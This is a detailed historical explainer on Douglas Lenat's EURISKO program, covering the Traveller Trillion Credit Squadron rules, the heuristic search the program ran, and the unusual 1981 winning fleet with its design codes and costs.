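# EURISKO and the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments of 1981 and 1982

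## What were the Trillion Credit Squadron contest and the program that entered it?

Trillion Credit Squadron (TCS) was a wargame tournament in which each player designed a fleet of imaginary warships on a budget of one trillion credits and then fought the other players' fleets with dice. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, won the United States national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. He designed both fleets with the help of EURISKO, a program he had written to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. Both fleets looked odd to the other players, and both relied on combinations of rules whose effects the game's designers had not foreseen. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on the program, places the first tournament in San Mateo, California, and the second on a University of Maryland campus in Baltimore. Game Designers' Workshop (GDW), which published the game, ran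 both over the July 4 weekend as part of Origins, a national games convention.

### The game and its rulebooks

GDW published Traveller, a science-fiction role-playing game, in 1977. Players usually play interstellar travellers, and the early rules suited small ships. A supplement called High Guard, which GDW published in 1979 and revised in 1980 according to Freelance Traveller, added rules for designing large warships and fighting battles between them. Trillion Credit Squadron (TCS), a 1981 book, turned those rules into a contest. According to Lenat, an entrant needed three softbound books, about 200 pages in all: one on small ships, one on large ships, and one on fleets and combat.

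The first tournament, in 1981, almost certainly used the 1980 edition of High Guard as amended by TCS. Traveller Wiki's *Errata High Guard* records that this edition completely replaced the chapters on ship construction and space combat. It also treats the five-page "Rules and Rulings" section of TCS as official changes to High Guard. petedavies, a Traveller player who tried to reconstruct the tournaments on a fan forum, pointed out that the 1980 edition came out the year before EURISKO's first win, so GDW could not have written it in response to that win, as a story among players claims. He was still looking for a document that named the edition used, so the case for the 1980 edition rests on dates alone.

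Traveller grades technology on a numbered scale, and a ship's "tech level" determines which engines, weapons and computers its builder may use and how good they are. A reader of the TCS book reported in the forum thread *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* that the book capped tournament fleets at tech level 12 in 1981, 13 in 1982 and 14 in 1983. If that is right, entrants could expect to redesign their fleets every year whatever else the organisers decided, because a higher level changes what things cost. Another player in the thread noted that power is much cheaper at level 13, as are agility and the largest guns.

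### Designing a ship and a fleet

A trillion credits is 1,000,000 MCr (million credits), enough for twenty ships at 50,000 MCr each or a hundred at 10,000 MCr each. Johnson (1984) reported that designing a single ship involved about fifty factors, in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, a magazine-style account based on an interview with Lenat.

*High Guard III* (McKinney, 2008) gives a full set of steps for ship design. It is a fan revision of the 1980 edition that keeps its general scheme and adds some weapons and options. The designer first picks the size and shape of the hull. Size is a volume, measured in tons of liquid hydrogen, and everything aboard has to fit inside it. The designer then chooses the engines. A starship has a manoeuvre drive for ordinary space and a jump drive, which carries it up to six parsecs (about twenty light-years) in a week. A power plant powers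 both drives, and fuel tanks supply the power plant and the jump drive. The designer then adds a bridge, a computer, armour, weapons, defensive screens and quarters for the crew.

Weapon mountings come in three sizes. A spinal mount is a single very large gun built along the length of the ship. Bays hold medium weapons, and turrets hold small ones, which the designer groups into batteries that each fire and take damage as a unit. Weapons include lasers, missiles, particle accelerators, "energy guns" that throw hot ionised gas, and meson guns, whose particles pass through armour and decay inside the target. Some equipment is only for defence, such as sandcasters, which throw up a cloud of grains against incoming fire, and nuclear dampers, which disarm nuclear warheads.

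A ship's survival depends heavily on two ratings, armour and agility. The armour factor measures how well the ship resists damage when hit. Agility, from 0 to 6, measures how well it evades fire, and is set by the energy the power plant has left after supplying the weapons and other systems. Adding guns without a bigger power plant therefore makes a ship easier to hit. Armour takes up space and money that could have gone to a bigger power plant.

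A player's design in the forum thread *High Guarding again* gives an idea of how a ship's tonnage and cost were divided. It is a small escort of 1,900 tons, drawn up under the 1980 rules at a higher tech level than the tournament allowed. Fuel fills 988 tons, armour 304, the power plant 228, and the weapons, including one missile bay, 60. Of the listed price of 2,170 MCr, the power plant accounts for 684, the armour for 547 and the weapons for about 23. Small weapons therefore added little to a ship's price, and players spent mostly on protection and power. This ship has no spinal mount, which would have changed these proportions.

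Builders could also make a cheaper hull by hollowing out an asteroid. A "buffered planetoid" kept a thick layer of the rock, which served as cheap armour but used up volume.

Lenat gives 100 ships as the legal maximum for a fleet. He also says that ships able to take on and process fuel in the field had to hold at least 10% of the fleet's total fuel tonnage. In the game's fiction, ships burn hydrogen, which they can skim from the atmosphere of a gas giant or draw from an ocean. Only a suitably shaped hull can skim, and raw fuel needs a purification plant before it is safe for a jump, so a fleet with no ships equipped to refuel would be stranded after its first move. Players in the 1981 tournament thread also mention a minimum jump range. Neither the refuelling rule nor the jump range directly affected who won a battle, so an entrant who cared only about winning had a reason to meet both as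 cheaply as possible.

### One round of battle

Fleets fight in rounds of twenty minutes each, and McKinney's revision divides a round into nine steps. Players who quote the 1980 text on the forums give nearly the same wording for the rules on the battle line, the reserve and the breakthrough, which matter most later in this account.

First, each player divides the fleet into a battle line and a reserve line. Ships in the battle line can fire and be fired on, while ships in the reserve can do neither as long as the battle line holds.

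Each player then rolls a die for the initiative. The side with more ships able to fight in its battle line adds one to its roll, and so does the side with the more agile fleet. The rules rate a fleet's agility by its least agile ship, including those in reserve, so one ship can lose the whole fleet this bonus. The winner becomes the "attacker" for the round and chooses long or short range, except that the first round is always at long range. Missiles work best at long range, and most guns work best at short range. Energy guns cannot fire at long range.

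Before firing begins, both players announce certain decisions, the defender first. A ship may try to leave the battle by jumping away or outrunning the enemy. It may instead give up its offensive fire for the round and use the power for evasion.

In the firing step that follows, the two players take turns presenting one of their ships as a target, largest first, until every ship in both battle lines has been presented. The opponent names the batteries that will fire at each target before rolling any dice. No battery may fire twice in a round, so a spinal mount, however destructive, can sink at most one ship per round.

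For each battery that fires, the player goes through up to four stages.

1. The roll to hit. A table gives a number for each strength of weapon, and the player must roll that number or more on two dice. The target's agility counts against the roll, its size matters too, and the computers on both ships shift the result.
2. Defensive fire. The target's owner may assign sandcasters, lasers or other defensive batteries to a particular hit, and the attacker must roll again to get through. A battery that fires in defence cannot fire at the enemy in the same round.
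3. Passive defences. Screens, and for some weapons the shape of the hull, call for another roll of the same kind. They work against every hit and never run out.
4. Damage. A shot that has passed everything goes to the damage tables.

The tables that Lenat typed into EURISKO show how much these numbers vary. For the energy gun at short range, the number to hit falls from 8 for the weakest battery to 4 for the strongest, which raises the chance of a hit on two dice from about 42% to about 92%. Against a target with agility 6, the required numbers rise to 14 and 10, before adjusting for size and computers. The strongest battery then hits one time in six, and the weakest never hits, since two dice total at most 12. The numbers in the defensive table vary similarly, from 12 for a weak energy gun to penetrate the strongest sandcaster to 0 for a strong gun to penetrate a weak one.

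The damage tables give specific kinds of damage. Lenat wrote entries for results including lost weapons, fuel, engine power and crew, a destroyed computer, a critical hit, and a ship being "vaporized". Damage takes effect only after all firing is over, so a ship destroyed during a round still fires in that round.

If every ship in one battle line can no longer fire offensive weapons, the other side achieves a breakthrough and may fire at its opponent's reserve, which can only defend itself. Pursuit of fleeing ships follows. The last step covers refuelling and similar tasks, including reviving the "frozen watch", a spare crew that some ships carry in cold sleep. According to Lenat, players in 1981 could also pull damaged ships out of the front line, repair them and send them back to fight, an option that the organisers later removed.

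The system is very abstract. It has no map, and all ships in a battle are always at the same distance from the enemy. One player in *High Guarding again* observed that a 200-ton trading ship with one laser turret can hold the battle line for as long as the laser works, and can screen any number of ships of any size behind it. Other players in the thread tried to justify this with decoys and sensor ghosts. The first player thought the screen was only a construct of the rules, which seems right. Because players had so few decisions left to make once a battle began, Lenat judged most battles "tactically trivial" and held that the designs of the two fleets settled them. A player in the 1981 tournament thread thought this undersold the game, because choosing which ships to put in the line takes some intelligence. Both can be right, since choosing a battle line was a real decision but was limited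 to the ships a player had brought.

### The tournament

Both tournaments were single-elimination contests with six rounds, allowing up to 64 entrants. After each battle, all of the winner's lost ships were restored and all damage was repaired before the next round. Most battles took two to four hours.

This format rewarded a narrow kind of fleet. Losses didn't matter as long as the last ship afloat was one's own, so a player could plan to lose half the fleet in every battle. Nobody had to worry about supply, holding territory or the aftermath of a battle. Several players in the 1981 tournament thread later complained on these grounds that the winning fleet would have done badly in a long campaign. They may well be right, but the 1981 entrants knew from the rules that they were preparing for a series of separate duels against opponents with the same budget.

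### Lenat, AM and EURISKO

Lenat was then in his early career, an assistant professor at Stanford who also consulted for the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto. He was interested in heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide a search when there are too many possibilities to test them all. Lenat (1981), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, a report that he finished about three months before the first tournament, starts from a simple definition: a heuristic is a piece of knowledge that can suggest plausible actions to follow or implausible ones to avoid. To be of use it needs two parts, an "if" that describes a situation and a "then" that recommends an action. One of his examples comes from mathematics:

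IF f takes two things of the same kind A and gives a B, THEN define g(x) = f(x, x).

The rule is to take an operation on two similar things and see what happens when both are the same. It turns multiplication into squaring, addition into doubling, and subtraction into a function that is always zero.

His doctoral program, AM (for Automated Mathematician), ran on rules like this one. It started in the mid-1970s with 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, and it combined and altered the concepts to make new ones. It reached the natural numbers, then addition and multiplication, then divisors and prime numbers, and it proposed on its own the conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. After about 200 discoveries, it began to define useless concepts, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5%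 to under 10%, according to figures Johnson reports. Lenat attributed the decline to the heuristics, which he had written for sets. AM was by then working on numbers, for which it had no heuristics and no way to make any. When he added some by hand, the success rate rose only slightly.

EURISKO, which Lenat conceived in 1976, was his attempt to build a program that could discover new heuristics. A program that can discover new concepts by altering old ones can also alter its heuristics, if they are stored in the same form as concepts. Lenat had expected to do this easily by adding "heuristics" to AM as one more subject, but it took him years. He came to think that AM had worked partly by luck. It stored each mathematical concept as a short piece of code in the programming language LISP, which is so close to mathematics that a small random change to the code often produced another sensible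 concept. Heuristics written in LISP were much longer, and small changes to them almost always produced nonsense.

His remedy was to break up the lumps. EURISKO keeps everything it knows in records called units, which have named fields called slots. The unit for the energy gun is typical. Its IsA slot lists the gun's classes, including offensive and defensive weapons. Another slot points to a unit that holds the tables of numbers needed to hit. The Worth slot rates how useful energy guns are to a ship on a scale from 0 to 1000, and this rating fell from 500 to 100 during the simulated battles before the tournament. The MyWorth slot rates how useful the unit itself has been to EURISKO as a piece of data. The MyCreator slot names the unit's creator, which is Lenat for this unit and the responsible heuristic for any unit that EURISKO made.

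A heuristic is a unit like any other, with dozens of slots instead of one block of code. There are slots for a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant, a slower test of whether it is, each sort of action, and its worth, origin and average running time. Changing one slot leaves the rest intact, so the altered heuristic usually still means something. Because heuristics operate on units, they can operate on other heuristics or on themselves. Each kind of slot also has its own unit, which allowed the program to invent new kinds.

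EURISKO's results in elementary mathematics were modest. Lenat reports that after about 500 hours of running, it had considered about a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting. Of these, 11 were valuable new heuristics and 7 were useful new kinds of slot. None of the heuristics was a powerful one specific to set theory or number theory, which AM had also lacked. Lenat thought this might be partly because so many great minds had already studied the subject that little remained for a program to find by simple experiment.

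A wargame suited EURISKO better. In his 1981 report, Lenat had argued that a program can learn heuristics only where it can gather data for itself, and that mathematics, programming and games are the most suitable fields because they can be represented completely inside the machine. TCS existed entirely on paper, so a program that held the rules could simulate a battle without human help, determine exactly who had won and why, and test a different fleet a few minutes later. Few people had yet explored the possible designs, and most of those who had relied on analogies with real navies. Lenat added 146 units to EURISKO by hand to describe the game, from general ones such as Game and Weapon down to individual kinds of damage. He typed in the one for the energy gun on the afternoon of 4 June 1981, a month before the tournament.

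## How did EURISKO search for a fleet?

EURISKO searched by trial and error, guided by rules of thumb. It altered a fleet, simulated battles between the new fleet and earlier ones, compared the winner with the loser, and turned the difference into a rule about what to try next. In a passage that a player posted in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, Lenat calls the simulator the program's "natural selection" mechanism. The comparison fits only in part, because EURISKO used the results of its battles to choose later mutations, whereas mutations in nature are random.

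### Setting the program to work

Most of Lenat's 146 units for the game describe things, but two describe activities: playing a game and running a simulation. He later added tic-tac-toe and Go to make sure that the units about games in general were general. He also wrote three heuristics to manage simulated battles. One checked whether a battle was over, one tried to project its outcome, and one looked for battles that would never end. They could do this by tracking the relative strength of the two sides. If one side was stronger and its lead kept growing, the program could stop the battle and award that side the win. If the relative strength stayed much the same for several rounds, it could record a draw.

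EURISKO's search for a fleet began with a task to find examples of fleet battles, not a direct order from Lenat to design a winning fleet. The program worked from agendas, lists of tasks ranked by the reasons for doing them, and each broad topic had its own. The unit for playing a Traveller fleet battle had no examples on record, so a general heuristic added the task of finding some to the Games agenda. Lenat then selected the Games topic by pointing to it with a cursor. The program worked through a few higher-priority tasks, including defining the difference between games and two-person games, before it reached the one about fleets. Each example required designing fleets and then simulating the fighting, so this task set off the whole search.

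The program also made a task for each of the game's concepts. When the energy gun's task reached the top of the agenda, for instance, EURISKO might try modifying the gun or look for analogies between it and other weapons. The task kept a log of each attempt's duration and result, which other heuristics could use as data.

Lenat built the agendas to keep the program on one topic for long stretches. He thought research on a subject often stalls and then resumes after a lucky find, so a program that moved on at the first lull would make only superficial discoveries. In one run, EURISKO split the Games agenda into one list for Traveller fleets and another for all other games. The fleet list shrank as the program ran out of things to try, and days later EURISKO merged it back into Games.

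### One pass through the loop

Lenat supplied a sensible-looking starting fleet of twenty large ships, each fairly fast and moderately armoured, with some small weapons and one spinal mount. He had never played the game, and he told Johnson he had simply talked to people about it. The program then repeated the following cycle.

1. It mutated the fleet by changing the number of ships, their size, their weapons or some other feature.
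2. It checked the mutant against the rules and formulae for construction and threw out illegal designs. This saved a lot of time, because a simulated battle took between 2 and 30 minutes.
3. It fought a battle between two fleets.
4. It isolated the differences between winner and loser. The fleets were often similar, and most of the differences lay in the design of individual ships.
5. It framed many general rules, each of which would have been enough by itself to prefer the winning design.
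6. It tested these candidate rules quickly against the records of relevant past battles.
7. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets to separate them. Each new fleet followed one of the rules and broke the others.

Suppose, for example, that 25 heavily armoured ships beat 20 ships with lighter armour. The result fits both "more ships are better" and "more armour is better" equally well. If earlier battles don't distinguish between these rules, the program builds one fleet with more ships but thin armour and another with thick armour but fewer ships, and simulates again. This is an ordinary controlled experiment, and Lenat claimed no new technique of induction. He attributed the program's success to the way it stored its rules, in small slots that suited the subject.

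The mutations were random at first, but a pattern emerged in which fleets did better with more ships, smaller ships and more armour. Agility fell gradually as the armour grew heavier. Each new fleet beat its predecessor and a few randomly chosen ancestors. The program turned what it learned into very specific heuristics, which narrowed the next round of mutations. These heuristics held only for the 1981 tournament rules.

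Lenat reports no run in which EURISKO designed fleets by random mutation alone, so there is no direct measure of how much its heuristics helped. For another task, in which the program simulated competing animals, he reports that evolution made almost no progress with random mutation but went quickly once heuristics guided it. One of those heuristics recorded that improved animals with a change in one feature also tended to have a certain change in another, so later mutations altered the two together. Many features of a ship also depend on each other. Bigger guns need a bigger power plant, for example, so the same kind of guidance plausibly helped with fleets.

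Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. EURISKO then kept all three but lowered their worth somewhat. It treated the cycle as a sign of something like a local maximum, a design better than everything close to it but not necessarily the best overall. Small changes can't lead away from such a point, so the program next tried a very different fleet.

A weakness of the method is that battles in TCS depend on dice, so a worse fleet can win by luck. Lenat's paper does not specify whether the simulator rolled dice or used averages, or how often the program repeated a battle. The answer may survive in the Stanford archive SAILDART. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a web page about the archive, reports that Lenat's old directory there contains EURISKO and Traveller-related files.

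### General heuristics at work

EURISKO also had general heuristics that did not come from the game. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983), a companion paper, describes several of them and shows the same rule applied to mathematics, circuit design and fleets.

The rule that mattered most for evaluating fleets concerns conjectures. When the first few examples of something turn up, the program should list the properties of a typical one and check whether any of them hold for all the examples. In mathematics, AM applied this rule to 4, 9, 25 and 49, which have exactly three divisors each, and conjectured that all such numbers are perfect squares. In fleet design, the examples were battles. EURISKO noted how quickly a battle was won, what state the winner was in at the end, and how many tactical decisions the battle needed. It then tested the resulting conjectures in further mock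 battles and accepted those that held in most of them. Requiring a majority gave some protection against lucky dice.

Another heuristic is to study extremes. In its mathematical form, given an interesting function *f* and an extreme set *b* of its possible values, it defines the set of things for which *f* gives a value in *b*. With the function "divisors of" and the extreme "exactly two", this gives the prime numbers. With the function "agility" and the extreme "as high as possible", it gives the most agile ships the rules allow. Lenat says EURISKO used this heuristic heavily for fleets, applying it to agility, armour, variety of weapons and the time a ship took to engage the enemy. As a result, the program considered ships and fleets with extreme values early on.

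Another rule has EURISKO split a definition that has two parts joined by "and", and study each part separately. Its definition of a ship assumed some military capabilities, which can be offensive or defensive. After the split, a ship could have one kind without the other.

The rule from the previous section that turns multiplication into squaring, by making both inputs the same, can also be applied to fleet design, where it suggests giving one ship two roles. For example, it combines a fighter with the carrier that brings it to the battle, giving a fighter that can get there by itself. It also combines warships with the tankers held back with fuel, giving tankers that can fight. Lenat says that both ideas proved powerful. He presents the fighter as an application of this rule, but he also says that EURISKO first came across the idea more or less by accident and did not rate it properly, so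 the rule may not explain how the program found it. By the time he wrote the paper, EURISKO had heuristics that he believed would have rated the idea highly.

### The energy gun

The fall in the energy gun's Worth from 500 to 100 shows how the program learned and how it could go wrong. Over what Lenat calls "many tens of simulations", the program found that a ship could buy enough armour to be immune to energy guns, and almost all the simulated ships then did so. Ships that relied on energy guns kept losing, so the gun's Worth gradually fell.

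MyWorth, the unit's rating as a piece of data, fell from 500 to 400 for a separate reason. EURISKO had spent some time looking for analogies between the energy gun and other weapons, with little result.

The program also derived a heuristic from the gun's failure, that a weapon is probably not worth having in large numbers if it cannot hit at all at one range. Energy guns cannot fire at long range, so the rule fits the evidence, but Lenat says their main problem was armour. He still calls the heuristic a good one, though he says EURISKO reached it "mistakenly".

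EURISKO could make this mistake because the energy gun had two handicaps, its range and its weakness against armour, and either could explain every battle it lost. To separate them, the program needed battles in which a weapon had only one of the handicaps, or in which the targets had little armour. Battles of the second kind stopped happening once nearly all the simulated ships were heavily armoured. Lenat doesn't explain the error this way, but the explanation follows from the procedure he describes.

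The low rating, a Worth of 100, had a similar limitation, because it measured the gun's value against EURISKO's own fleets. Most of the human entrants' ships turned out to have little armour, so energy guns might have done better against them, although high agility would have protected many of them. EURISKO had no games by human players to learn from, so it could only find out what beat its own designs. Its success in the tournament depended on the winning designs also beating fleets unlike any it had recently fought.

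### The lifeboat and its killer

Most of the fleet developed gradually, but some of its strangest ships came from accidents. In one simulated battle, a fleet that Lenat describes as "otherwise-awful" lost every ship except a lifeboat, which was tiny, unarmoured, purely defensive and extremely agile. The lifeboat survived round after round because none of the enemy's large ships had a weapon that could hit it.

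The simulator's treatment of endless battles probably helped here. If neither side's strength changes for several rounds, the program can project a draw, so a terrible fleet would have drawn with one lifeboat and lost without it. Comparing the two results would show that the lifeboat made the difference. EURISKO turned the design into a strategy of including one such ship in the fleet.

Lenat's accounts of the lifeboat's origin differ slightly. In his main paper on EURISKO, he calls the discovery accidental. In the companion paper, he lists the tiny agile ship among the results of looking at extremes. Both may be true. The heuristic about extremes, or the one that separates defence from offence, could have given the program a reason to build such a ship, and the ship's survival in a lost battle could then have revealed its use by accident.

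An opponent might bring a lifeboat too, so a very general rule in the program began to look for ships that could destroy one. It eventually found a ship of moderate size with no armour, the largest possible guidance computer, the slowest possible engines for its size and equipment, and a single enormous particle accelerator. Players usually ignored that weapon because its broad beam glances off large armoured ships, but it is very easy to aim. With the big computer, it was just accurate enough to hit a lifeboat.

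Any normally armed ship would quickly destroy the lifeboat killer. The ordinary cycle of mutation and battle would have discarded it, since it made a fleet worse against almost every opponent. It survived because the program was looking specifically for a ship that could destroy lifeboats. The three types also form a circle like the ones described above, in which the lifeboat outlasts the normal warship, the normal warship beats the lifeboat killer, and the killer beats the lifeboat. A player who can afford only one type of ship is always vulnerable to another, but a trillion credits could buy a large number of warships and a few of each specialist.

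### "Nearly extreme"

The most general rule EURISKO learned was that in almost every decision about a TCS fleet, the right choice is nearly, but not quite, extreme. Lenat gives examples from the final design. Agility was 2, slightly above the minimum. The ships carried one of each type of small weapon, where a designer might have chosen none or many. The fleet had 96 ships out of an allowed 100.

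The copy of the fleet list in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* supports most of this. It lists 96 ships in six classes, and the main class has 75 ships with agility 2. The codes for that class appear to show one battery each of sandcasters, lasers and energy guns, and many missile batteries. If so, the program kept one energy gun battery on each of its main ships even though it had marked the weapon down to 100.

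The specialist ships do not follow the "nearly extreme" rule. The most agile class on the list has agility 6, the maximum, and three other classes have agility 0. Even for the main ships, the companion paper describes the armour and the variety of weapons as "maximal". The rule fairly summarises some important choices about most of the fleet, but "almost every decision" does need the word "almost".

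Neither paper explains why stopping just short of the limit works so well. A likely reason is that the last step to an extreme often does more harm than good, or gives up something that the rules reward having in any amount. For example, having one laser instead of none can matter under the damage rules even if the laser never hits anything, as the next section explains. The search didn't require an explanation, since the program only had to record which values kept winning.

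### How large was the search?

Lenat estimated that each ship had about 50 parameters, with about 10 values each, and that a fleet could include up to 100 different ships. That gives 10<sup>50</sup> possible ships. A fleet of 100 ships, each with its own design, has (10<sup>50</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>5000</sup> possible forms, or about 10<sup>4842</sup> if the order of the ships doesn't matter. These figures are rough because some parameters have fewer than ten values, others have infinitely many, and the construction rules forbid a great many combinations.

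Real fleets also used far fewer than 100 designs. The 1981 fleet had six, which reduces the number to about (10<sup>50</sup>)<sup>6</sup> = 10<sup>300</sup>, before counting how many ships of each class to build. No computer could test more than a tiny fraction of that. Lenat concluded that neither a systematic search nor random sampling was likely to succeed.

The size of the space alone does not show that a good fleet was hard to find. A ship with 50 parameters of 10 values each has only 450 variants that differ in a single parameter. A program that fought 10,000 battles could try all of them about 22 times over, moving to a better ship after each round. If improvements add up, as "more armour is better" suggests they did for a while, this simple method, called hill climbing, can improve a ship a great deal even in an enormous space. Lenat stored hill climbing and other equally general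 methods in EURISKO as rules. He reports that few of them ever produced a useful result and that their Worth was fairly low, but he was writing about the program's work as a whole, not fleets in particular.

Johnson says that EURISKO fought some 10,000 battles, which took weeks and led to the first winning fleet. That many battles would take 333 hours at 2 minutes each, or 5,000 hours at 30 minutes each. Lenat gives the computing time as 1,300 hours on the Xerox 1100, a personal computer built to run LISP. If the program did nothing else, each battle took just under 8 minutes on average.

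However, the 1,300 hours cover more than the first fleet. Lenat gave that figure in a paper he submitted in August 1982 and revised in October, after both tournaments. In an earlier paper, the journal version of his report on the nature of heuristics, he gave roughly 500 hours. To fit into 500 hours, 10,000 battles would have had to average 3 minutes or less, close to the bottom of his range. This is possible if most battles were short or the program stopped many of them early, but it leaves little time for designing fleets and testing rules. The 10,000 is therefore best read as a round number that is approximately right.

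The dates support the lower figure for the first fleet. On 4 June 1981 Lenat was still typing in basic equipment such as the energy gun, although he had already entered part of the game, because he made that unit by editing one for missiles. His two-page note, listed in dblp's *SIGART Newsletter, Volume 79* (1982), dates the program's work on the game to June 1981. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so one machine running nonstop could not have reached 1,300 hours before the July 4 weekend.

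Lenat ran the program overnight, for about 12 hours at a time, on one or more machines, and reviewed the results each morning. Thirty such nights give 360 hours per machine, so reaching 500 hours in that time would have required a second machine. The rest of the 1,300 hours presumably went into later runs, including those for the 1982 fleet.

According to Lenat, the game's designers had also used a computer to model TCS in detail with linear programming, and the results convinced them that the best fleet was one of about 20 behemoths. This was close to the fleet he first gave EURISKO and to what most entrants brought. Linear programming is a standard method for finding the best mix of quantities when the goal and the limits are all sums with fixed weights. For example, it can find the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient.

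Lenat is the only source for the model and doesn't describe it any further, so we can only infer what its error was. A linear model has to give each gun and each ton of armour a fixed value, but in TCS these values changed with the opponent. An energy gun was useful up to a certain thickness of enemy armour and useless beyond it. A spinal mount could sink at most one ship per round, whether that ship was expensive or cheap, so 20 behemoths could sink at most 20 ships per round with their main guns. That was enough to destroy another fleet of 20 behemoths, but it would leave at least 76 ships of a cheaper 96-ship fleet still fighting after the first round, unless the smaller guns sank more.

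## What was in the 1981 fleet, and which rules did it exploit?

The 1981 fleet had 75 identical armoured missile ships and 21 others in five smaller classes. GDW printed the designs that year in issue 10 of its magazine, the *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*. Designers & Dragons' *The Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society v1 Index* lists the two-page article as "Trillion Credit Squadron Winners". Players were still trading copies in 1995, when *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet* records a mailing-list discussion of the fleet by Munn, Clark and others. Mark Clark, who knew the designs from the magazine, reported that the article called the fleet "most unique" and did not mention a computer. His ship counts and tonnages match the full listing that another member posted from a separate file, except that he rounded the smallest craft up to 100 tons.

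| Class | Number | Tons | Agility | Armour factor | Main armament | Listed price each (MCr) | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 2 | 18 | Many small missile batteries; one battery each of lasers and energy guns | 13,030 | Main battle line |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 4 | 11 | Seven missile bays; 14 batteries each of lasers and energy guns | 17,584 | Tanker; carries one Wasp |
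| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | 0 | 14 | Spinal meson gun; many missile batteries | 22,291 | Heavy gun ship |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 0 | 11 | Spinal particle accelerator; 22 batteries each of missiles, lasers and energy guns | 27,802 | Lifeboat killer; carries one Wasp and one Bee |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 6 | 18 | One missile bay | 897 | Lifeboat |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | 0 | 10 | Two missile launchers | 128 | Unclear |

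The ships' roles are partly guesswork, because the listing is almost all numbers. Lenat's paper explains the main ship, the lifeboat and the lifeboat killer, and players have worked out the rest from the designs. Four Garters and three Quellers have exactly enough room for seven Wasps and three Bees.

### Reading a ship's code

Traveller encodes a warship as a string of letters and digits. The string for the main ship is BA-K952563-J41100-34003-0, and *Note to Self* (2025), a post on a wargaming blog, explains it character by character.

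- **BA** is the type of ship.
- **K952563** covers the hull and machinery: size K (from 10,000 to just under 20,000 tons), shape 9 (a buffered planetoid), jump drive 5, manoeuvre drive 2, power plant 5, computer 6, and a crew size of 3, meaning a number with three digits.
- **J41100** covers defences: armour J, sandcasters of strength 4, a meson screen and a nuclear damper of strength 1 each, no force field, and no repulsors (projectors that push missiles away).
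- **34003** covers offensive weapons: lasers of strength 3, energy guns of strength 4, no particle accelerator, no meson gun, and missiles of strength 3.
- **0** means that the ship carries no fighters.

Letters continue the count after 9 but skip I and O to avoid confusion with digits. J is therefore 18, not the 19 that the blog post gives.

The main ship's jump drive is within the jump-3 limit for tech level 12 when the external fuel tanks are attached. The ship's code rates it as jump-5 because the code describes the ship without those tanks. A jump drive takes up 1% of a ship's tonnage, plus another 1% for each parsec of range. This drive fills 666 tons, which is 6% of the bare hull (jump-5) but only 4% of the 16,650 tons of hull and tanks together (jump-3).

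A second line of the listing gives the ship one battery each of sandcasters, lasers and energy guns, and V batteries of missiles. V normally means 29, which would make 32 batteries in total, but Lenat wrote of "50 or so" weapon batteries per ship. The magazine may have redefined the letter, as players sometimes do when a ship has more batteries than one character can show. A ship may mount one turret per 100 tons, so this one could have 111. If three turrets held the single batteries, the other 108 could form 54 missile batteries of two turrets each, which would agree with Lenat's figure.

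### The price of the fleet

The listed prices add up to about 1,226,800 MCr, almost 23% over the budget of 1,000,000 MCr. GDW would probably have noticed that, so Lenat presumably paid less than the listed prices.

High Guard's discount for ships built in series would account for the difference. A player's sample warship in *What is a Safari Ship?*, a forum thread on ship construction, has a nominal price of 12,698 MCr. Each ship built to the design costs 80% of that price, and a separate 21% is charged once for the design. The first ship therefore costs 101% of the nominal price, apparently the full price plus a 1% architect's fee, and each later ship costs 80%.

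At 80%, the 96 ships come to about 981,500 MCr. The extra 21%, charged once for each of the six classes, adds about 17,200, and the external fuel tanks add about 500. The total is roughly 999,150 MCr, or 99.9% of the budget. The thread does not include the rule behind the sample, but a total this close to the limit is probably not a coincidence.

The fleet may have stopped at 96 ships because of its budget. By the same calculation, Lenat had about 850 MCr left, and main ships cost about 10,400 MCr each after the discount, so he could not have bought a 76th main ship. He could have added a few more Bees, but they would hardly have helped. Lenat gave the 96 ships, out of a legal 100, as an example of EURISKO's "nearly extreme" rule.

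### A fleet of rocks

Lenat reported that EURISKO came to favour more and smaller ships, and many people have since pictured the fleet as a swarm of tiny craft. One reader commented on *Note to Self* that he had imagined fighters until he saw the designs. Only ten of the 96 ships travelled inside others, but a player who had not been there wrote on a forum that the fleet took half an hour to launch because every ship released more ships.

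At 11,100 tons, the main ship was small only compared with the battleships it fought. A Traveller ton is a volume of 14 cubic metres, so the ship was the size of a ball of rock about 67 metres across. In McKinney's revision of the rules, escorts run up to 5,000 tons and cruisers start at 20,000, so this ship falls between the two. In a fleet of twenty battleships, each could cost nearly five times the discounted price of the main ship. The small craft, the Wasps and Bees, made up less than 1% of the fleet by either tonnage or price.

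Every ship in the 1981 fleet had an armour factor of at least 10, and 85 of the 96 had agility 2 or less. Ten ships had agility 0, so the fleet could not get the initiative bonus for greater agility, but it earned the other initiative bonus by having more ships in the line. Some retellings describe the fleet as unarmoured or agile, probably through confusion with Lenat's 1982 fleet, most of whose ships he describes as very fast and completely unarmoured.

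### Armour beyond the limit

*Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982) lists most of the gaps in the rules that this fleet exploited. Doug Housman, who ran TCS tournaments, drafted these changes in early 1982, after the first season, and a copy with comments from two readers survives in Lenat's old directory at Stanford. Housman reports that the winners had been "Rocks" rather than the sleek wedge-shaped warships people expected, and that the best weapon was the nuclear missile. He was writing about a whole year of tournaments, so other players had evidently found some of the same gaps. Many of them also tried to get round the limit on pilots by using robots.

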